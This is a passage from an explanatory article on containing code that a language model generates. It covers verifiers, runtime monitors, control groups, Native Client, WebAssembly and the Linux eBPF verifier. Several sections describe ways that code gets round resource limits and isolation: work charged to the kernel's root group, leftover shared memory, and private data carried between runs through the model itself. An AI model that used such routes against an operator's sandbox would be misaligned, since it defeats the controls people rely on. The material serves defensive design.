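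A method called k-induction gets around this by assuming that several passes in a row were safe. If two passes in a row were safe, both numbers must be at least 512. The third pass writes to the same cell as the first, so it is safe too. Once the checker has confirmed the first two passes directly, it has proved that every pass is safe.

### What current verifiers manage

The annual Competition on Software Verification measures how well automatic tools do all this. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest round, which tested 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks in the programming language C. Each task combines a program with a property, such as never reaching a certain error function or always terminating. A verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each task, about 30 times what the sales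 program may use.

*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) compares several of the leading entrants with a verifier that translates C programs into circuits. It lists bounded model checking and k-induction among the methods these entrants use. The table shows how the top-scoring verifier did in each of the six main categories, according to Beyer and Strejček. A false alarm means that a verifier reported a violation in a correct program, and a wrong proof means that it approved an incorrect one.

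| Category | Tasks | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaching an error function | 14,375 | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

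Results vary even more between narrower groups of programs. The SV-COMP (2026) results site lists a best score of 982 out of 1,319 points for programs with loops, and 3,456 out of 4,440 for one group of Linux device driver tasks. The best score on code from Intel's TDX module, which helps isolate virtual machines from their host, was 71 out of 1,014.

These results are a poor guide to how many generated programs a checker would approve. Nearly half the tasks about error functions come from a single group called "Hardness", and a typical spreadsheet script may be much easier. But the competition covers C and Java, while services such as Anthropic's run Python.

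The figures for correct programs are closer to what an operator needs, because a sandbox that relied on a checker would run only programs proved safe. SV-COMP counts 24,567 C tasks with correct programs. The verifier UAutomizer proved the most, 11,686 (48%), averaging about a minute of processor time for each, but it also approved three incorrect programs. Goblint came second with 10,364, averaging about eight seconds each, and made no wrong proofs. A faster tool can evidently prove much of what the slower one can, though even eight seconds is a long time to check a 10-second run.

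A verifier can produce a wrong proof even when its method is sound, because the software that implements the method may have bugs. The verifier may also interpret a program differently from the machine that runs it. Beyer and Strejček complain that C and Java lack a clear formal definition of what their programs mean. Three mistakes in nearly 12,000 approvals might be acceptable if nobody wrote programs to fool the verifier, but an attacker who finds one such mistake can use it repeatedly.

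### Safe, unsafe or unknown

A checker with limited time and memory needs three possible answers: safe, unsafe and unknown. The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct proof earns two points and a correctly reported violation earns one, while a false alarm loses 16 and a wrong proof loses 32. Answering "unknown" scores zero, so claiming a proof raises the expected score only if the proof is more than 94% likely to be correct.

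An operator who runs hostile code needs a stricter standard than 94% and has to reject any program for which the checker returns "unknown". Otherwise, an attacker could get through with a program like the one with the cryptographic hash. The operator also has to reject a program if the checker crashes or runs out of memory, since a hostile program could be designed to cause that.

If the answer is "unsafe", the harness can ask the model for a new version and include the input that causes the violation. If it is "unknown", the checker may be able to identify the loop it couldn't analyse, and the model can replace it with one that runs a fixed number of times. Another option is to restrict the language from the start, as Linux does for eBPF programs, which run inside its kernel.

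Evidence from whoever wrote the program can also reduce the checker's work. In the competition, verifiers must often supply a witness, a file of evidence that another tool can check. For a correct program, this may include loop invariants. Beyer and Strejček report that the organisers cut the time for checking such a witness from 15 minutes to five, to encourage evidence that is much easier to check than the original problem was to solve.

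### What a bound leaves out

Stopping a program at its time limit doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Files that the program creates can also have effects later. If the sales program saves its chart as a web page, the page can contain a script. When the user opens the page, the script runs in their browser, outside the sandbox's limits on time, memory and network access.

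Several short runs can also add up to a long one if each can leave a file for the next. Suppose a program loads the saved state of M from a file, continues M for nearly 10 seconds, and saves the new state. If M halts, the program writes to cell 0. A checker with a copy of the file can decide whether the next run is safe by executing it. But if the file can grow without limit, deciding whether any run in the series will ever break the policy is the halting problem again. A fixed amount of storage makes the question decidable, but the number of possible states of a 5 GiB disk, like the one in Anthropic's service, has about 13 billion digits.

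A trial run on the current file covers only the next run. A proof that covers every possible input avoids this problem, because the saved file is part of the input. If a program obeys the boot-sector policy whatever the file contains, it obeys the policy on every run in the series.

Some policies also need to apply across runs. For example, the sales program may not send anything over the network once it has read `sales.csv`. If the first run copies the figures into `out` and the operator lets a second run read that folder, the second run can send the copy to anyone without opening `sales.csv`. Both runs obey the rule, but the figures are no longer private. A time limit on each run has the same weakness, since a thousand runs of 10 seconds take nearly three hours.

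Starting each run in a fresh sandbox removes the saved files, but the model can still carry information between runs. If the first program prints the sales figures, the harness passes them back to the model, which can write them into the second program's code. The second program can then send them without reading any file. To keep the figures private, the network rule would have to apply to every program the model writes after seeing them.

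## Which rules can be enforced while the program runs?

A monitor watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step, so unlike a checker, it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. For example, it can let the program N from the boot-sector proof run and block the write to cell 0 if N attempts it. N then satisfies the policy whether or not the program M inside it halts.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies this kind of monitor can enforce. His definition of such a monitor covers firewalls and most of the protection mechanisms in operating systems and processors.

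### Three conditions

Schneider's monitor has only one response to an attempted violation, which is to end the run. It can use the steps taken so far and the step the program is about to take, but it has no information about later steps or about other runs the program could have had. If A is again the set of runs that a policy allows, such a monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

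1. Each run counts on its own. A program obeys the policy exactly when every one of its runs belongs to A, so nobody has to compare one run with another.
2. Nothing repairs a violation. If a finite run t is outside A, every longer run that begins with t is also outside A.
3. Every violation happens after finitely many steps. If an infinite run is outside A, some finite beginning of it is already outside A.

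The second condition is necessary because a program might stop at any moment. If a monitor allowed a violation that a later step was supposed to correct, the program might stop before reaching that step.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, a rule whose every violation shows up at some finite point in a single run. For example, "The program never creates a file outside `out`" is a safety property, but "The program eventually saves a chart" isn't, because a run that hasn't saved a chart yet could still save one later. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce all of them, and the main exceptions are rules about time.

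The theory implies that two monitors watching the same program together enforce both policies, so an operator can use a separate mechanism for each of the sales program's four rules. A monitor for a strict policy also enforces any looser one, though it will stop some runs that the looser policy allows.

### An automaton for the network rule

Schneider describes monitors as security automata, each of which has a set of states and a list of the events it accepts in each state. Before the program carries out a step, the automaton checks for a matching transition. If there is one, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to the next state. Otherwise, the run ends.

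His first example forbids sending a message after reading a file, which is almost exactly the sales program's network rule. It needs two states:

- In the state "not read", the automaton accepts every event. Reading the file moves it to the state "read", and any other event leaves it where it is.
- In the state "read", the automaton accepts every event except sending a message, and it never leaves this state.

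Suppose the sales program fetches exchange rates, reads `sales.csv`, saves a chart, and then tries to post the totals to a website.

| Event | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send a request for exchange rates | not read | Allowed, state unchanged |
| Read the first line of `sales.csv` | not read | Allowed, state becomes "read" |
| Write `out/chart.png` | read | Allowed, state unchanged |
| Send the totals to a website | read | No transition, so the run ends |

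The automaton stores only one bit, however long the program runs. Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider sees no reason to expect that the policies used in real systems will.

The hard part is defining the events. If "read" covered every file, Python would trigger it by loading its own libraries before the program's first line, and the request for exchange rates would fail. "Send" is easy to define too narrowly. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition must include them all. A filter that looks only for the names of well-known network commands would miss a program that opens a connection itself.

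The program must also be unable to tamper with the automaton. If it could change the stored bit back to "not read" after reading the file, it could then send anything.

A monitor that examined every instruction could be very slow, but this rule only requires checks at system calls. A program inside a container can reach files and the network only through these calls, which already transfer control to the kernel, and the code between them runs at full speed. Another option is to insert the automaton into the program itself. Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes that did this for Intel machine code and Java, adding checks to the code and removing those that analysis showed to be unnecessary.

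### Access, information and availability

Schneider applies his theorem to three families of policy. One of them, access control, restricts which operations a program may perform on which objects. These policies are safety properties because the forbidden operation is the violation. The sales program's rules about reading and writing files are access control policies.

Information-flow policies restrict what someone can learn. Suppose nobody watching the network may learn anything about the sales figures. One program reads the sales file and sends "yes" if sales exceeded a million and "no" if they didn't. Another reads the file, ignores it, and sends "yes" or "no" based on a coin toss. Only the first program leaks information, but each of its runs is also a possible run of the second. A monitor that allows every run of the harmless program therefore also allows every run of the leaky one.

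Whether a message leaks anything depends on what the program would have sent if the figures had been different. A monitor observes only the actual run, so information flow fails the first condition. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as one against sending anything after reading the file. That rule would stop both programs, although one is harmless, and it wouldn't stop leaks through channels that don't count as sending.

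Availability policies prevent one user or program from denying a resource to others. A policy that only forbids waiting forever isn't a safety property, because any finite wait could still end. It becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. If the limit is five seconds, a six-second wait violates the policy, and no later event can undo the violation.

### Rewriting the program

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitors with checkers and program rewriters. In their model, a monitor can read the program's text, so it can enforce any policy that a checker can decide. The monitor runs the check as soon as the program loads and stops the program if it fails the check. It can also enforce policies that are undecidable in advance, such as the boot-sector rule.

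A rewriter changes a program before it runs. The new program must obey the policy, and if the original already obeyed it, the new one must behave equivalently. Rewriters can build a monitor's checks into a program and can also enforce some policies that no monitor can.

Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that protects a secret file in a folder. A program obeys the policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to compare the real run with a run without the file. It could try simulating the second run alongside the first, but equivalent runs don't have to match step by step, so it might wait forever for them to match. A rewriter avoids the comparison by changing the program so that any listing of the folder omits the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

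Containers rely on a similar idea. If the operator makes only `sales.csv` and `out` visible inside the container, nobody has to judge what the program would do with the user's other files.

The comparison also led Hamlen and colleagues, including Schneider, to correct the earlier belief that monitors could enforce every policy that met Schneider's conditions, as long as an algorithm could check each finite run. They showed two reasons why this class of policies is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

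A monitor's response may itself break the policy. For example, a monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce a policy that a program must never stop.

A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose a service gives a program access to a resource and can't revoke it. When the program signals that it has finished, the service gives the resource to another program. The policy is that a program may send this signal only if it will never use the resource again. To block a false signal, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will use the resource again, which is undecidable in general. If the monitor waits until that happens, two programs may already have access to the resource.

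Hamlen and colleagues therefore propose a narrower class of policies that meet the earlier conditions and that a rewriter can also enforce. The rewritten program must obey the policy even when its built-in checks intervene, which rules out the troublesome cases.

### Monitors that edit a run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which are monitors that can end a run, suppress a program's action or insert an action on its behalf. Suppressing and inserting actions lets them enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

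If the sandbox kills the sales program while it is saving a chart, half a chart may remain in `out`. An operator might want a rule that `out` contains only complete charts whenever a run ends. A half-written chart breaks this rule, but the next few writes repair it, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to stop it at the first write. An edit automaton can hold back the writes while the program continues as if they had succeeded, then carry them out once the chart is complete. If the program stops halfway through the chart, `out` is unchanged. Databases use the same technique for transactions.

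Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any of what they call renewal properties, provided the property allows the empty run and an algorithm can check whether each finite run obeys it. An infinite run obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property.

They also give a reasonable policy that isn't a renewal property: a program must eventually close everything it opens. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file eventually, but at least one is always open after the first step, so the monitor could never release the actions it was holding back.

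A monitor also can't hold back every kind of action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't pretend to send an email if the program then needs the reply. Likewise, the sales program can't continue without the exchange rates it requests, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request when the program makes it.

### Events that a monitor can't prevent

The theory so far assumes that a monitor can prevent any step by ending the run. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, and actions that it can only observe. A monitor cannot prevent a clock tick, and most monitors cannot prevent an administrator from changing someone's permissions.

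They illustrate the difference with two rules about time:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver a response within three time units, unless it stops in the meantime.

Both rules are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the first, which bans logins for a set time after a failure. The monitor counts clock ticks after a failure and refuses any login until enough time has passed. The second rule requires a response within three time units of a request. If three units pass without a response, the next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. Ending the run before then would avoid the violation, but Basin and colleagues don't allow a monitor to end a run that still obeys the policy, and the response might still have arrived in time.

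Basin and colleagues use this distinction to give exact conditions for enforceability. Every violation must be traceable to a finite beginning of the run that ends with a controllable action, an algorithm must be able to decide whether any finite beginning is still acceptable, and the policy must allow the empty run. If a finite automaton describes the policy, an algorithm can decide whether the policy is enforceable, although the problem is PSPACE-complete. The problem is undecidable for automata that also have an unlimited stack. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends the approach from two kinds of action to a range of degrees of control.

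Schneider had already noticed the problem when he discussed availability. He classified a maximum waiting time as a safety property, but added that no monitor of his kind can enforce one measured in seconds, because stopping a program doesn't stop the clock. A maximum measured in execution steps is enforceable, because the count stops with the program. Basin and colleagues turned this exception into a general theory.

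The same distinction applies to a 10-second limit. "The program may execute no instruction after 10 seconds" is like the rule about logins, because the monitor can watch the clock and refuse any instruction after the deadline. "The program must deliver a chart within 10 seconds" is even harder to enforce than the rule about responses, because stopping the program early would break it too. A timeout can therefore free the host's processor without ensuring that the user gets a chart.

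### Timeouts and control groups

With a wall-clock timeout, the harness starts a timer along with the program and has the kernel kill the program when time runs out. The timer keeps running while the program waits for a slow disk or while other programs use the processor, so the same program may finish on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one. A limit on processor time avoids this by counting only the time the processor spends on the program. But a program that sleeps forever uses almost no processor time, so a sandbox needs a wall-clock limit too.

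A program can also start other processes, and killing only the original one may leave the rest running. Linux's control groups address this by letting an operator manage a set of processes together. According to *Linux Security and Isolation APIs* (Kerrisk, 2023), control groups began at Google in 2006 and 2007 as "process containers" and joined the main version of Linux in January 2008. The first release had three controllers, all for processors, and developers later added controllers for memory and other resources.

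Gao, Gu and colleagues explain how the main limits work in *Houdini's Escape* (2019). An operator can give a group of processes a quota of, say, 50,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, or half of one core. Once the group has used its quota, the kernel pauses its processes until the next period begins. Another controller limits the number of processes, so a program that endlessly starts copies of itself soon gets an error instead of a new process. Child processes automatically join their parent's group, so a program can't gain a larger allowance by splitting into more processes.

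The kernel limits memory by keeping a running total for each group that requests it. *Losing the Beat* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the kernel labels each piece of memory with the group that requested it and adds the amount to that group's total. The kernel refuses any request that would take the total over the limit, and subtracts memory from the total when it is freed.

These mechanisms enforce different kinds of rules. A request for memory is a controllable action, so the kernel can enforce a 512 MB limit by refusing any request that would exceed it. A processor quota only slows a program down. Under the quota above, a program stuck in an infinite loop would run at half speed forever, so the operator still needs a timeout.

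### Counting instructions

Metering limits how many steps a program takes instead of how many seconds. The program starts with an allowance, pays for each step, and stops when it can't pay for the next. A compiler or rewriter can add the necessary checks before the program runs. In this simplified program, each pass through the loop costs four units:

```
fuel = 1000
while there are rows left:
    fuel = fuel - 4
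    if fuel < 0: stop the program
    read the next row
    add its amount to the total
```

A file with 250 rows uses exactly 1,000 units, and the program finishes. With 251 rows, `fuel` drops to −4 at the start of the last pass, and the program stops before reading the last row. The rest of the program must be unable to change `fuel`, for the same reason that it must be unable to change the network monitor's stored bit.

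A limit on the number of instructions a program executes is the kind Schneider found enforceable, because stopping the program also stops the count. Some WebAssembly runtimes offer this limit and call it "fuel". Ethereum, a blockchain on which many computers run the same programs and must agree on the results, calls its version "gas". A limit in seconds wouldn't work there, since a fast computer might finish a program before the limit when a slow one didn't. With gas, they all stop at the same instruction. Whoever requests the run pays for the gas, and if it runs out, the system undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee.

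A step count is only a rough guide to time. An instruction that fetches data from main memory can take far longer than an addition. Calls to the host are a bigger problem, because a single call might make the host compress a huge file. If that call counts as one step, a program can cause a great deal of work while using little of its step limit. Designers therefore have to assign each host function a step count that reflects the work it may cause, and operators who want to limit running time in seconds still need a clock.

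### Work charged to someone else

Control groups have the same weakness, because the kernel and other software do a lot of work on a program's behalf. Gao and colleagues looked for work that a process could trigger without its own group having to pay, and found four methods that don't require administrator privileges:

- A process can cause the kernel to start a new process. The parent is then part of the kernel, so the new process joins the root group, which has no limits.
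- It can create work for kernel threads that are already running. These also belong to the root group.
- It can trigger work in a system service, such as the one that records log messages.
- It can cause interrupts, which make the processor pause its current task to deal with an event. The kernel doesn't charge any group for the work it does while handling them.

Gao and colleagues tested these methods in five case studies with Docker containers on a local machine and a dedicated Amazon server. Each container had limits on processor time, memory and disk bandwidth, and could use only certain processor cores. Even so, a container could consume as much as 200 times its limit of a resource such as processor time. Attacks also reduced the performance of particular workloads in other containers by 95%.

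These figures come from deliberate attacks on 2019 software, and developers may have closed some of the routes since. An ordinary buggy program is unlikely to come close to these figures. But the attacks show how a program can exhaust a machine while its recorded usage stays within the limit. The kernel enforces the limit correctly, but only on the work it charges to the group, which can be less than the work the group causes. A microVM should narrow the gap, because the guest kernel's work counts towards the virtual machine's limit, although the host still handles some disk and network operations itself.

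Li and colleagues found a more recent gap involving memory. Containers can share a namespace, which gives them the same view of certain resources. Suppose containers A and B share the namespace for communication between processes. A requests a large block of shared memory and exits. The system deletes A's control group, along with its record of that memory, but the memory survives because B still uses the namespace. The kernel counts memory toward a container's limit when a process requests it, not when a process uses it, so B can keep using the block without it counting toward B's limit. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a commercial platform, where the two containers exceeded their memory limits at no extra cost.

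The problem could affect an agent that runs each generated program in a new container but lets the containers share a namespace, as containers in a Kubernetes pod do by default. Each program might stay within a 512 MB limit but leave some memory allocated, so the total would grow with every run.

Li and colleagues found the weakness in all the popular container tools they tested, and reported four vulnerabilities and one bug. Docker's developers confirmed the problem but said that platforms such as Kubernetes should deal with it. Red Hat, which maintains a similar tool called Podman, attributed it to the Linux kernel. An operator can fix it by placing all containers that share a namespace under one parent group with its own limit, because the memory still counts toward the parent's limit after a container exits. This doesn't work if the containers share the namespace with the host, since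 the limit would then apply to the host's own services. For that case, Li and colleagues modified the kernel to track the leftover memory, which reduced the performance of real applications by an average of 3.6%.

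## How can code be restricted so that a checker can approve it quickly?

No checker can judge every program correctly, but an operator can require programs to follow a form that guarantees safety and reject any that don't. The checker then only has to recognise the form. For example, it might check that each write is preceded by a line that stops the program if the cell number is below 512. Engineers have used the same idea on real machine code since 1993.

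### Masking every address

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes how to run an untrusted module inside a larger application. The usual protection is to give the module its own address space, a separate view of memory that the processor enforces, but switching between address spaces is too slow for modules that call each other constantly. The paper's technique, software fault isolation, instead keeps everything in one address space, gives the module its own region, and modifies the module's code so that it can't write or jump outside that region.

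Address masking is one way to confine the writes. Suppose a machine has 65,536 memory cells, numbered from 0000 to FFFF in hexadecimal, where the digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. The module owns the 4,096 cells from 3000 to 3FFF, whose addresses are exactly those that start with 3. Before each write, the modified code runs two extra instructions, which set the first digit of the address to 0 and then to 3.

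| Address the module computed | After the first instruction | After the second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3A10 | 0A10 | 3A10 |
| 71C4 | 01C4 | 31C4 |
| 0005 | 0005 | 3005 |

The mask doesn't change the address 3A10, which is already in the region. A write to 0005, in the boot sector, is redirected to 3005. The masked address always starts with 3, whatever address the module computes, so the checker doesn't need to trace where the address came from.

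Masking prevents damage outside the region but doesn't report the mistake. A faulty module overwrites its own data at address 3005 and keeps running, and it may produce a wrong answer. A correct module behaves as it did before but runs slightly more slowly.

Machine code can jump to an address that it computes during the run, so a hostile module could prepare a bad address and skip the two masking instructions by jumping straight to the write. Wahbe and colleagues guarded against this by reserving some of the processor's registers, which are small stores for the values it is working on. Only the masking instructions may change a reserved register, and every write takes its address from one. If the module jumps straight to a write, the register still holds an address inside the region from the last time the mask ran.

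### How Native Client checked machine code

Reserving registers leaves programs short of them on a processor that has few, as older Intel chips did. Instructions on those chips and their x86 successors also vary in length, and a program can jump into the middle of one. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load the number 32,973 into a register. But if the program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, a Linux system call that someone reading the code from the beginning would not see.

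Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, described a sandbox that Google built to run x86 code from websites in a browser. Its rules about form solve both problems:

1. The code consists of blocks of 32 bytes, and no instruction may cross from one block into the next.
2. Just before any jump to a computed address, the program must round the address down to a multiple of 32. The rounding instruction and the jump must be in the same block.
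3. A jump to a fixed address must land at the start of an instruction, and never between a rounding instruction and its jump.
4. Some instructions, including system calls, may not appear at all.

If a program computes the address 1,029, in the middle of a block, rounding changes it to 1,024, the start of that block. Computed jumps can land only at the start of a block, and the rounding comes before the jump within the same block, so no jump can skip the rounding. The first version of Native Client used a hardware feature of x86 chips to confine reads and writes. Later versions for other chips confined writes in software by masking their addresses, and the same rules kept a program from jumping past the mask.

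The checker decodes the program from the first byte to the last. It compares each instruction with the rules, along with the previous instruction when a rule covers a pair, and records where each instruction starts. It then checks that every fixed jump lands on one of those starting points. Because it never simulates the program, the checking time doesn't depend on how many times a loop runs.

Approved code can affect the rest of the computer only through interfaces that Native Client manages. Chromium's documentation for the ARM version gives the overhead as about 10% compared with ordinary code. It also notes that the compiler is untrusted, because the checker examines the compiler's output. The same would be true of a language model that wrote the machine code directly.

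### WebAssembly

WebAssembly has since replaced Native Client in browsers. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) calls it one of the most widely used forms of software fault isolation. Native Client's checker looked for dangerous constructions in ordinary machine code. WebAssembly's designers instead created an instruction set in which many of those constructions can't be written.

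WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. Before a program runs, a validator reads each function once from top to bottom, recording the type of each value on the stack but not the value itself. Three instructions are enough to write the number 7 to address 100:

| Instruction | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Put the integer 100 on the stack | integer, |
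| Put the integer 7 on the stack | integer, integer |
| Store the top value at the address below it | (empty) |

This store instruction needs two integers. The validator would reject the program if either value were missing or had a fractional part. It would accept both 100 and 4 billion, because both are integers; whether a value is in range is checked only when the program runs.

A WebAssembly program can't jump to an arbitrary address. Its code consists of nested blocks and loops, and a branch can go only to the end of an enclosing block or the top of an enclosing loop. The program also declares which types each loop expects on the stack, which is in effect a loop invariant about types, so the validator doesn't have to work through the loop repeatedly to discover them. A function call either names a particular function or picks one from a table while the program runs. When it uses the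 table, the runtime checks that the entry exists and that the function has the expected type. The program can't alter its code or return addresses because they are outside the memory it can write to.

A WebAssembly program's memory is one continuous block with addresses that start at zero. *Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to confine it. The runtime adds a base address to every address the program uses, and surrounds the block with guard regions, which are ranges of addresses with no memory behind them. An address in standard WebAssembly has 32 bits, and an instruction can add a fixed offset of up to 32 bits, so no access can reach further than 8 GiB past the base. If the runtime reserves that whole range but puts memory behind only the first megabyte, every access either lands in that megabyte or makes the processor stop the program, so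 the runtime doesn't need to compare each address with a limit. Reserving addresses uses almost no memory, but a typical process would run out of addresses after about 16,000 sandboxes. When a runtime can't reserve enough, it can insert an explicit comparison before each access.

Engineers have tried to make this faster with newer hardware. Arm's memory tagging extension attaches a small label to each piece of memory and blocks any access whose label doesn't match. Researchers had reported that WebAssembly programs ran between 1.04 and 1.34 times as fast with this form of isolation on a Google Pixel 8 phone. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) attributes those figures to a bug. The earlier system used a type of memory mapping that doesn't support tags, so the checks were probably not running. New measurements on the same phone showed slowdowns of up to 3.65 times.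 A system that relies on tags alone must also tag the memory of the whole application, so code outside the sandbox gets slower too.

### What validation guarantees

If the runtime works correctly, each instruction in a validated program receives values of the types it requires, and execution follows only paths that the program's structure allows, whatever the input. The program also can access nothing outside its own memory except through functions that the host supplies.

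The third property lets a checker guarantee some policies before the program runs. Suppose the sales program is in WebAssembly, and the operator supplies one function that reads `sales.csv`, another that writes inside `out`, and none for the network. The program lists the functions it needs, and the runtime refuses to start it if the operator hasn't supplied them all. The network rule then holds on every run, but the program can't fetch exchange rates. If the operator did supply a network function, validation couldn't determine when the program would use it, so a monitor would have to enforce the rule.

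Validation doesn't limit running time. A program that loops forever can pass, so the operator still needs a timeout or an instruction count. The runtime can enforce the 512 MB rule by refusing to enlarge the program's memory beyond that size.

Validation also doesn't stop a program from corrupting its own memory. Suppose a programmer writes the sales program in C and compiles it to WebAssembly. The program reserves 16 bytes for a customer's name, starting at address 1000, and stores the name of the output file, `chart.png`, at address 1016. It then copies the first customer's name without checking the length. If that name has 25 characters and ends in `notes.txt`, the last nine characters replace `chart.png`, and the program saves its chart over `out/notes.txt`. Every write is inside the program's memory, so no guard region stops the copy.

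Whoever wrote that row of the spreadsheet has therefore changed what the program does without leaving the sandbox. An attacker who overwrites other data might be able to make the program misuse any function the host has supplied. An operator can limit the damage by supplying few functions.

The guarantee also depends on the compiler that runs after validation. The validator checks WebAssembly code, but the processor runs machine code compiled from it, so a compiler bug can break the isolation. Native Client avoided this risk by checking the machine code itself. Some researchers have instead built WebAssembly compilers that they can prove correct.

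Many generated scripts are written in Python, which has no equivalent validator. But an operator can compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly, as the Pyodide project has done. The WebAssembly validator then needs to check only the interpreter, and the guarantee covers every script the interpreter runs, because a script can do only what the interpreter can do.

### A checker inside the Linux kernel

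Native Client and WebAssembly rely partly on protection during the run, such as masks and guard regions. The eBPF verifier in Linux checks much more before the program runs. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record system events. The kernel compiles an approved program to machine code and runs it alongside the kernel's own code, with no separate memory region to contain it. The verifier must therefore establish beforehand that the program uses only memory it is allowed to use and that it always stops.

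The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes a check with two steps. The verifier first examines the program's structure and rejects it for faults such as unreachable instructions. It then simulates the program along every path from the first instruction, recording whether the program has written to each register and whether the register holds an ordinary number or a pointer (a memory address). The verifier rejects a program that copies a register it never wrote to. If a program adds two pointers, the verifier treats the result as an ordinary number, so the program can't use it to access memory.

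For ordinary numbers, the verifier tracks which values are possible. A byte from a network packet is between 0 and 255. If the program tests whether it is greater than 8, the verifier records 9 to 255 on one branch and 0 to 8 on the other. If the program multiplies the original byte by 14, the result is between 0 and 3,570, and its last bit is 0 because 14 is even. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) lists five records that the verifier keeps for each register. Four are ranges, which cover signed and unsigned readings of all 64 bits and of the lower 32. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown.

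This method is a form of abstract interpretation, which means computing with sets of possible values instead of single values. A set may include values that the register can never hold, although these can cause the verifier to reject safe programs. It must not omit any value that the register can hold, because the verifier could then approve an unsafe program.

The documentation gives an example of a program that passes. In simplified form, it checks that a packet has at least 14 bytes and then reads two of them:

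```
data = address of the packet's first byte
end = address just after its last byte
if data + 14 > end: stop
read 2 bytes, starting at data + 12
```

The packet could have any length when the program starts. On the path that continues past the third line, the verifier records that bytes 0 to 13 are safe to read. The last line reads bytes 12 and 13, so the verifier accepts the program.

Suppose the author writes `data + 13` in the last line. The program would read bytes 13 and 14, and byte 14 is outside the safe range, so the verifier would reject the program. The program would work on most packets, so a tester who never tried one with exactly 14 bytes could miss the error.

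### A budget for the checker

Each "if" in a program can double the number of paths, so 20 of them can produce more than a million. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025) gives the example of a program with six instructions and one "if". The verifier has to simulate nine instructions to follow both paths, because the paths share the last three and it simulates those once for each path.

The verifier reduces this work by pruning. At each instruction where it may prune, it compares the current state with the states in which it reached that instruction before. Suppose it has found that the rest of the program is safe when a register holds any value from 0 to 100. If a second path arrives with that register between 5 and 10, and everything else matches, the verifier can stop checking that path. It also ignores registers that the rest of the program never reads, so more states match.

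Even so, the work can grow too large, so the verifier has a limit. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, it explores at most a million instructions, and a program from an unprivileged user can contain at most 4,096. *Did you know?* (2023) explains that a program without branches could have nearly a million instructions and still pass, but branches use up the allowance faster.

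Vishwanathan and colleagues measured this on test programs they wrote. The verifier explored three instructions for each pass through a short loop, so 50,000 passes took 150,013 instructions, and 350,000 passes exceeded the limit. Another program made a series of random choices and stored each one, so no two paths reached the same state and pruning couldn't help. With 16 choices the verifier explored 393,224 instructions, and with 18 it exceeded the limit.

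When the verifier reaches its limit, it rejects the program, as any checker of hostile code must. But the limit can be restrictive, since a processor could run the loop with 350,000 passes in about a millisecond.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

A checker can reject a safe program for reasons other than running out of budget. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest, and the program is safe.

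The verifier tracks the position and the length separately and doesn't record how one depends on the other. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the second record might end as late as byte 1,600. It rejects the program, even though the two numbers can't both be 800. Tracking such relationships is possible, but it takes more time and more code inside the kernel.

A verifier can also reject a safe program because it finds an error on a path that no run can take. Vishwanathan and colleagues give an example in which a register always holds 15. The verifier's record of the register's bits shows this, but one of the ranges it keeps for the register is still 0 to 15. The program tests whether the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the test as possibly true and followed that branch. There it narrowed the range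 to 0 to 10, combined this with the bits, and got a range from 15 to 10, which is impossible. It then reset the register to "any value" and kept checking the path instead of abandoning it.

Kernel developers fixed such cases one at a time for more than three years. In one incident, after a machine rebooted, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking tool, and a whole Kubernetes cluster lost its connections.

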